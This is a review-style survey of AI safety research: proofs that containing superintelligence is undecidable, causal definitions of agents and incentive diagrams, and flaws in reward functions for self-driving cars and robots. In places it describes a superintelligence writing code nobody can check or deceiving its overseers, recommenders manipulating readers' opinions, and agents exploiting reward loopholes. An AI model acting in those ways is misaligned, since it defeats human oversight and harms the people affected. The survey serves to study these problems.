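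The paper's own example of a hard problem supports CSER's position. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols of any machine that has the same number of states and eventually stops. No general procedure identifies busy beavers, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still in doubt. But in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

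CSER responds to the added assumption by arguing that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people choose calculations that help with the task at hand.

The assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. A machine could read a program from its input and simulate it step by step, skipping every instruction to harm humans. It can simulate any program, and its language contains a harmful operation, so it meets both conditions. Yet anyone who reads its code can see that it never carries out the harmful operation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, similarly concedes that the 2016 preprint's proof works "but only for arbitrary programs".

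Another gap is in the definition of containment, which requires the control procedure to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A procedure that blocks any program it can't prove harmless will block every harmful one, and the theorem implies only that it will sometimes block a harmless one too. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors could be harmless programs that were blocked. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must block, provided that it may either allow or block the programs in neither group.

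Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building systems that are safe by construction. Developers would start from a few operations proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. The article's preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple version for a neural network that always finishes running. A "judge" function checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a safe default. This guarantees that the system satisfies the judge, but the judge itself is difficult to write, as is the cost function in safe reinforcement learning. The proposal also requires a limit on running time, because an agent that runs such a network in a loop may never finish.

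### Agents that write and run code

CSER suggests that the paper's conclusion can be avoided with an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The best defence of the conclusion is that, by 2026, many of the AI agents developers build routinely write and run programs.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that this reintroduces the halting problem. They model an agent as a fixed language model connected to a computer. In the proof, which splits HaltHarm into two requests, the agent has the computer run a harmless program and, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program stops, so no procedure can predict the behaviour of every such agent.

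It also weakens CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. An agent that runs any program it is given as input is one particular system, and its developers may know every line of its code, yet no procedure can decide, for every input, whether the agent will do harm.

Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes the question decidable, but it can still be very hard to answer. Franco and Gershenson prove that this limited version is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and all known methods for such problems can take exponentially long. For programs with a time limit, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct must, for some programs, run for about as long as the limit itself.

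Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Melo and colleagues can therefore combine verified parts only if they also have a proof that the combination is safe.

Restricting a program enough to verify its safety can also make it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to formal verification and replied that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. In their view, a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't do so under such restrictions. Pérez-Acle's results give them some support. If a rulebook n bits long never approves an unsafe program, it also fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in individual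 cases, and more computing power doesn't remove it.

All of these theorems are about worst cases. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it comes mainly from programs written to defeat the checker. This is more reassuring about ordinary software than about a superintelligence, which might have reasons to write code that nobody can check.

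The defence works against a plan to build a powerful general system first and find a perfect checker for it later, but it doesn't show that a system designed for verification from the start would be useless. The claim that such a system couldn't solve society's hardest problems is a guess about engineering that the paper's theorems don't address.

### The theorem in the press

Most of the coverage did not distinguish between checking every program and controlling one. The Max Planck Society, where Cebrian and Rahwan worked, announced in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". ScienceAlert's answer to whether we could control one was "Almost definitely not", on the grounds that we can't simulate a machine we don't comprehend. The proof doesn't depend on whether we comprehend the machine, since HaltHarm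 is two lines long and easy to understand. The paper may have encouraged the mistake by stating that a checker must simulate the machine, although the proof also covers checkers that only read the code.

No advance in ordinary computers would make containment possible, because the procedure doesn't exist. Robitzki wrongly reported in *Scientists*, a story for the website Futurism, that containment would take "technology far more advanced than what we can build today". The error may come from the press release, which said nobody could build the algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing".

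Some outlets were more careful. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) at least made clear that the argument was about algorithms. IMDEA Networks, Fernández Anta's institute, titled its announcement *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a much milder headline than Max Planck's. Alfonseca gave the most accurate short summary in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No'* (2021), where he said that a superintelligence can be controlled "in some cases, but not all".

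Motherboard had already covered the preprint in 2016 and raised much the same objection as CSER later did, that being unable to predict what a program will do doesn't stop anyone from building it to behave properly in the first place. Alfonseca replied that it "would not be feasible" to make sure a superintelligence never caused harm, a stronger claim than the one made to Synced.

### From preprint to journal

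Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues released the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, in 2016, four years before they submitted the paper to JAIR in June 2020. The theorem, its proof, the assumption and the corollary are essentially the same in both versions. The main changes are caveats. In the abstract, "such containment" became "total containment". In the journal version, they explain that Turing's theorem doesn't stop people from predicting whether some programs halt, and that the busy beaver problem may be solvable for any given number of states. They also specify that no *single* algorithm can handle every case of containment, add the remark about approximate solutions and error rates, and say more about earlier proposals for confining an AI.

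Reviewers may have asked for these caveats, or Alfonseca and colleagues may have added them on their own. The title, the overbroad version of Rice's theorem and the claim about simulation remained after peer review. The abstract described the simulations that strict containment requires as "infeasible" in 2016 and, more strongly, as "impossible" in 2021.

No journal seems to have published a direct rebuttal. CSER posted its response on its own website, and Fox's paper is a preprint. JAIR's AI and Society track publishes paired viewpoints, a format that would have suited a reply. The closest journal article is the 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues in Scientific Reports, which accepts that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems and makes a case for what to build instead. Another journal article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, again argues from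 the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

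## Causal definitions of agents in Artificial Intelligence

AIJ published two papers in 2023 on how to recognise an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly at DeepMind, proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Its companion paper, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), supplies much of the mathematics. Researchers have already used the definition to find mistakes in published safety arguments, but nobody can yet use it to search a real AI system for agents.

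### Diagrams of incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal model of a decision. It has three kinds of variables: decisions, which an agent makes; utilities, which the agent tries to maximize; and chance variables, which cover everything else. Researchers draw them as squares, diamonds and circles, respectively. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

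Safety researchers use the diagrams to work out what a system would gain from influencing. Suppose a program recommends articles and earns utility when the reader clicks. The recommendation affects the reader's opinions, which affect the clicks. Because the opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, the program may earn more utility by changing them, perhaps by nudging readers towards extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. If the diagram has no such path, the program gains nothing by changing readers' opinions. Developers can look for such risks before training a system, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in the blog post *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*.

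But the conclusions are only as reliable as the diagram. Modellers often assume which variables are decisions and which are utilities, and a wrong label can make a dangerous system look safe.

### Firms and rocks

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't.

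Under an earlier definition, proposed by Laurent Orseau and others in 2018, a system is an agent if a goal compactly describes its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent. The definition also fails for very simple choices, because a description as short as "left" cannot be compressed.

### The mouse and the cheese

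The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it meant to with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

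pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

An ordinary causal model of this example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the iciness, p, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is q. An intervention can change an event, as when someone pushes the mouse to the left once, or a mechanism, as when someone puts the cheese on the left most of the time, for long enough that the mouse gets used to it.

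The best policy depends on both p and q.

| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |

The first algorithm finds the arrows by taking each pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, changing one of the pair and checking whether the other changes. With p fixed at 0.75, moving q from 0.9 to 0.1 switches the mouse from right to left, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. With q fixed at 0.9, moving p from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from the iciness to the policy. Forcing a new policy on the mouse changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

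The policy responds to both mechanisms, but the mouse only wants the cheese. The algorithm separates ends from means by cutting variables off from their effects. Setting q to 0.5 does this for the mouse's position, which then makes no difference to its chance of getting the cheese. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, so the policy still responds to q.

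The algorithm also checks that the mouse responds to q because its choice can affect the outcome. When p is 0.5, the choice has no effect on where the mouse ends up, and the policy stops responding to q, as an agent's policy should. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*.

The second algorithm turns the arrows into a game diagram, an influence diagram that can include several agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Here the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy, so the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable. When there are several decisions and utilities, those connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A third algorithm works backwards from a game diagram to the mechanisms.

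Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under certain assumptions. They assume that agents always choose the best available policy and do not switch between equally good ones without a reason. They also assume that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, and that only the mechanisms of decisions can receive terminal arrows. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and no two agents can share a utility.

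The last assumption excludes the assistance game, a case alignment researchers care about, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer. Because the person and the robot have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. The algorithm also fails to detect an agent that can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

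In 2021 several researchers, including Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, proposed a safer recommender. It would receive utility for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of the reader's original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase its utility. Their diagram has no path from the recommendation through the changed opinions to the utility, and they judged the design safe.

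Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If developers train the predictor on past readers' clicks, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictor, which changes the policy the recommender learns. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which the new definition counts as goal-directed influence. The original diagram fits both the safe and unsafe versions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentive diagrams only when no mechanism except a policy depends on another mechanism.

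Paul Christiano privately raised another case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when the prediction is right. A modeller might reasonably treat only the critic as an agent. The critic's decision then doesn't affect its utility through the state of the world, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world, although it obviously does. The algorithms show that the actor adapts too, so the correct diagram has two agents.

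That explains the error but doesn't give the right answer, because the existing definition of an incentive covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent maximising reward. The incentive appears in that diagram, but they didn't justify the simplification. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) justified it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by proving that the simple diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that it preserves the causal relations that matter. They also used this approach to measure how far different voting rules turn a group of voters into a single agent.

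A smaller correction concerns another 2021 paper, in which Langlois and Everitt modelled systems whose decisions a human can override. They drew the policy as an ordinary decision with an arrow into it from the override, which could suggest that the system sees each override before it decides. In the corrected diagram, the policy responds to how overrides generally work, and each decision depends only on the current state.

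### Before and after the choice of policy

Kenton and colleagues took mechanism variables from a then-forthcoming paper by Hammond and colleagues. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003. Hammond and colleagues require the arrows in such diagrams to be causal, so that one can ask about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise. They also add mechanisms, and call the result a *mechanised game*. In this game, a rule specifies how each agent's policy depends on the other mechanisms. Typically, the agent chooses a best response to everyone else's policy.

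Their example is a job market. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The only information available to the firm's automated hiring system is whether the worker went. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

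If someone forces the worker to go to university after both sides have settled on their policies, the hiring system can't adjust. University costs 1.5 on average, so the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if the system hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Either is possible because in one kind of equilibrium nobody goes to university, so the firm's payoff doesn't depend on how the system would treat a graduate.

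Now suppose a lottery gives every worker a 50% chance of going to university, and the firm knows this before it sets its policy. The firm can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so the system hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which they don't. A test for agency needs the pre-policy kind, because a system can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) later proved that every causal intervention in a causal game can be broken down into primitive ones.

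Both AIJ papers drop the assumption, popular in causal machine learning, that changing one mechanism does not change the others. The assumption holds for the physical law relating air temperature to altitude, but not for a firm that changes its hiring policy when it hears about a lottery.

### Choosing the variables

Kenton summarised the paper on the Alignment Forum in *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). The sharpest objection there came from Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors. Carey agreed that the definition works once someone has sorted the variables into events and mechanisms, but doubted that anyone could do this objectively for a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that joins a fight has any inner representation of wanting to protect its queen. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed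 how to identify them.

Everitt accepted that the method needs the division between events and mechanisms, and pointed to an appendix that derives it for repeated games. In one example, a program repeatedly picks a slot machine, and its policy in the second round depends on what it won in the first. Leaving out the first round's events turns this dependence into a direct arrow from the machine's odds to the policy, and merging the two rounds gives a diagram with mechanisms. But a commenter on *Discovering Agents* pointed out that a reflective agent, such as a person, can change its policy in response to a single event. This blurs the line between events and mechanisms, and very capable AI systems would presumably blur it too.

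The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the paper's example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings makes it the utility. Kenton and colleagues find none of these labellings unreasonable, since people talk about designers in all three ways. This dependence is more worrying in a safety audit, because an auditor who leaves out the system's actual goal will mistake a step towards it for the goal.

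Even with the right variables, the definition can be too broad. Jørgensen and colleagues note that every variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, since all behaviours are then equally good. They therefore reserve "non-trivial" agency for variables whose behaviour changes with their circumstances.

### Whether anyone has to run the experiments

The experiments are demanding because the experimenters have to change how the world responds to the system, make sure the system can find out about the change, and wait for its policy to settle. They then have to repeat this for many combinations of variables.

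When a reader asked how long the algorithm would take to run, Kenton guessed that the time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of pairs. The algorithm as written also tries every combination of values for the remaining variables, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no variable. Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce their number, and expected that the merged model would still show whether any agent was present, though not how many.

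Everitt replied that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", because the work's main value is conceptual. When another reader objected that the paper repeatedly mentions "causal experiments" and "real systems", Everitt admitted this was slightly too strong. Everitt explained that it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because that ties the concept of an agent to something definite, but the diagrams are mainly meant to make informal arguments precise.

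The recommender and actor-critic cases support Everitt, because Kenton and colleagues found both errors by reasoning through an experiment without running it. Still, this achieves less than the title *Discovering Agents* suggests. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), from the AAAI conference, says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the preprint's abstract.

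### Systems that no longer adapt

If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent because it adapts the policy to its surroundings, but the trained policy generally doesn't because it is frozen after training.

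Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Everitt answered Carey's question about reflexes in the same way, with evolution as the designer.

This is inconvenient because developers deploy the trained policy, which can do damage in pursuit of a goal even if it would never adapt. Language models are a less clear case. Their weights are fixed after training, but they can change their behavior when a prompt describes a new situation, so they arguably adapt without retraining. Everitt hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which would include humans but probably not ants. Proper agents are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training.

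### What adaptable agents must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. The proof shows how to recover this model from the agent's choices.

In the mouse example, suppose an observer doesn't know q, the chance that the cheese is on the right. The observer lets the mouse learn that with probability m the cheese will be placed on the left, and that otherwise nothing has changed. With p at 0.75, the mouse should go right as long as (1 − m)q is above 0.5. If it switches to the left once m passes 0.444, the observer can calculate that q is 0.5 / (1 − 0.444), or about 0.9. The proof applies the same method to mixtures of interventions, finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. An agent that makes the right choice for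 every mixture must in effect encode the probabilities somewhere.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. The model here consists of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which don't always reveal which variable causes which. Handling many goals may therefore require less causal knowledge than handling many changes to the world. The theorem doesn't apply to myopic agents, which consider only the immediate result of an action. The paper gives an algorithm for extracting the model from an agent's behaviour and suggests that researchers could use it to debug agents.

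These theorems fit the thermostat case rather well, because a designer who builds a different thermostat for each kind of heater has to understand heaters, but no single thermostat does.

Two 2026 papers continue this line of work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* considers robust decisions under uncertainty. In engineering, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result about general agents as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

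### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Matt MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote it, later helped devise a score for goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The score is how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is another mouse, which can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from a model of a cheese-seeker that is right 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual move is

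0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system that can't affect the goal at all scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure, unlike the earlier definition, doesn't need anyone to label variables as mechanisms. But it reintroduces the problem of the rock. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision among ten sizes, and only one blocks the pipe, the rock gets the highest possible score. Kenton's definition avoids this because it depends on what would happen if the pipe were wider, which no record of actual behaviour can show.

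*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is sceptical about measuring goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts the aim but argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to measure it. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and a model with bad goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations.

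It is also hard to tell whose goal a language model is pursuing. In experiments on deception, researchers often give the model a goal in its instructions, and that goal may fully explain its behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective, which is a stricter test than adapting to consequences. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour had shown a model to pass this test as of September 2026.

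## Reward functions and what they leave out

Three journal papers bear on whether a reward function can express what people want. Silver, Singh and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (AIJ, 2021) that an agent could acquire every ability associated with intelligence by maximising one reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues show in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (AIJ, 2023) that most of the reward functions they could test give a self-driving car a higher score for crashing than for staying parked. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have a robot learn about harms its designers forgot in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (JAIR, 2022).

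### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and his co-authors, all at DeepMind, propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment, that is, as means to getting reward. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the place, and mislead other animals about it, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. The main AI example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, which received no reward until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

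Silver and colleagues argue that abilities will arise from rewards that don't specify them. This is a stronger claim than that someone can design a reward to produce a chosen behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice develop general intelligence, though they make no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

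In a footnote, they distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the older claim to be true.

Neither hypothesis implies that any reward leads to good behaviour. Silver and colleagues think intelligence would emerge under many different rewards, even +1 for each round pebble collected. To collect more pebbles, an agent might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or build a corporation. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, an agent's intelligence is not evidence that its designers chose the right reward.

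TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says the paper repeats the claim instead of supporting it. The complaint about vagueness is fair for the phrase "can be understood as", since almost any behaviour maximises some reward. Slides for a McGill University course describe the paper as a thought experiment. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, but today's language models are not a clean test of it, because developers train them to predict human text before using any rewards.

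### Whether one number is enough

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that most real decisions involve several conflicting objectives. Designers usually combine these into a scalar, or single number, by adding them up with weights, but some good compromises can never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

Suppose one way of driving scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for each. If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the third way of driving, even for a passenger who insists on at least 3 for each and would accept only that one. Alternating between the first two would average 5 for each, but every trip would still score 0 for either speed or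 comfort.

This rules out weighted sums but not single-number rewards in general. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores, given at the end of each trip, would select the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues' argument is stronger for lexicographic preferences, which compare options on one objective first and use the next only to break ties. If safety comes first, no gain in speed makes up for even the smallest loss of safety, and in general no single number can represent that preference. But when an agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

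Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. Yet evolution produced these separate drives while selecting only for reproductive success. They accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones in the same way, but reply that building them in is more practical. This concedes much of their case against the hypothesis as a claim about what a single-reward agent can do.

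Their safety objections are stronger. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector favourably and never mention the danger. They also list bluffing and hiding information among the social skills that reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues argue that software trading a household's solar power should not submit bluff bids, even when these would earn the most. Silver and colleagues also don't suggest any reward that would make a general AI safe.

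Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent track its objectives separately, so that people can see the trade-offs and change them. Such an agent might also notice when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, the system could call a person or shut down instead of guessing how much the parrot is worth. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers even with separate objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) brought the argument to alignment researchers in an Alignment Forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Separate objectives make a system easier to correct, but a list of objectives can still leave something out, as a single reward can.

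### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues, mostly at the engineering company Bosch, examined what designers leave out of reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, writing to the authors for missing details. From this they developed eight sanity checks.

| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
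|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to act instead of for results | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A higher score for something people agree is worse | Crashing scores above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Gambles that people would refuse | One crash for every five safe trips is acceptable |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | A car circles to collect reward for progress |
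| 5. Missing attributes | Results that nobody included | Without passenger comfort, the car brakes and accelerates violently |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Results counted twice | Collision and repair penalties both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves | The reward may fail in situations they didn't try |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper omits part of the problem | Readers can't tell when a trip ends |

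Failing any of the first four means that something is wrong with the reward function, while failing one of the others is a warning.

Reward shaping, the subject of the first check, is common because it speeds up learning. A car that receives reward only on arrival may drive for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add hints, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Researchers know ways to add hints without changing which policy is best. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Eight of these were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight discussed whether its hints changed which policy is best.

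Designers of eight reward functions explained how they developed them, and all eight used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and conditions for ending a trip.

### A crash, a safe trip and a parked car

The second and third checks compare three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. Almost everyone would rank the completed trip first and the crash last. Knox and colleagues were able to estimate the total undiscounted reward for each trip under nine of the ten reward functions.

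The driving simulator CARLA was published with a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of extra speed. Its penalties were 2 for moving entirely into the other lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. A safe trip of 1 km that ends at 60 km/h earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A crash halfway, in the wrong lane, earns

500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

and staying parked earns 0. Destroying the car cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

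A reward function for crossing road junctions does better. The car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. A safe crossing takes 4 seconds, while a parked car waits until the 20-second limit.

| | CARLA | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1,003 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 501 | −10.1 |

The junction function ranks the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues ask how much risk it allows. If p is the probability of a safe crossing, driving and staying parked are equally good when

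0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the function favours driving as long as the car covers at least 110 metres per collision.

Seven of the nine functions give the crash a higher score than staying parked. The other two rank the trips correctly but allow far too much risk. The stricter of the two requires only about 1 km of driving per collision, a crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate is roughly 2,000 times that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The totals depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven failures came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. But most of the margins are too wide for other reasonable assumptions to reverse the result.

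Designers have a reason to keep the penalties low. The crash penalty in CARLA's reward function would have to be about a million to make more than one crash per 1,000 safe trips unacceptable. An agent that still drives badly would then get the most reward by never moving, and would stop learning. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

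They do not offer a finished reward function, and their attempts at parts of one show why. Rewarding the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but objected that nobody can check by hand for every bad behaviour a reward might encourage in traffic.

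### Learning the penalty after deployment

Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that designers will always miss some attributes, and let people point them out once the robot is at work. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly. The designers modelled everything the task requires but overlooked a rug, so the robot pushes the box over it and dirties it.

The robot keeps its original reward and learns a separate penalty for side effects. It collects feedback about particular actions, trains a model on it to predict the penalty for other actions, and then plans again. The main task has priority, but the robot may give up a limited amount of reward, called the slack, to reduce the penalty.

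Suppose the shortest route takes 20 steps and crosses the rug, while the shortest clean route takes 24. Without discounting, the robot needs a slack of 4 to avoid the rug. To calculate the slack, Saisubramanian and colleagues find the best plan, ban every action that has a side effect, find the best plan again, and take the difference. If no plan is left, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

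The planning rule enforces a slack of δ one action at a time. No action's expected long-run reward may fall short of the best available by more than (1 − γ)δ, so that the discounted shortfalls add up to at most

(1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ

With γ at 0.95 and δ at 4, the limit is 0.2 per action. This is stricter than the slack itself, because it rules out a detour that loses all 4 at a single turn.

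They tested the method on two tasks, each with five layouts, in simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares. In the box task, the penalty was 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one. In the driving task, a car could drive through puddles at full speed or half speed. Driving at half speed made no splash but counted twice as much against the car as driving at full speed. The penalty for splashing was 10 near a pedestrian and 5 elsewhere.

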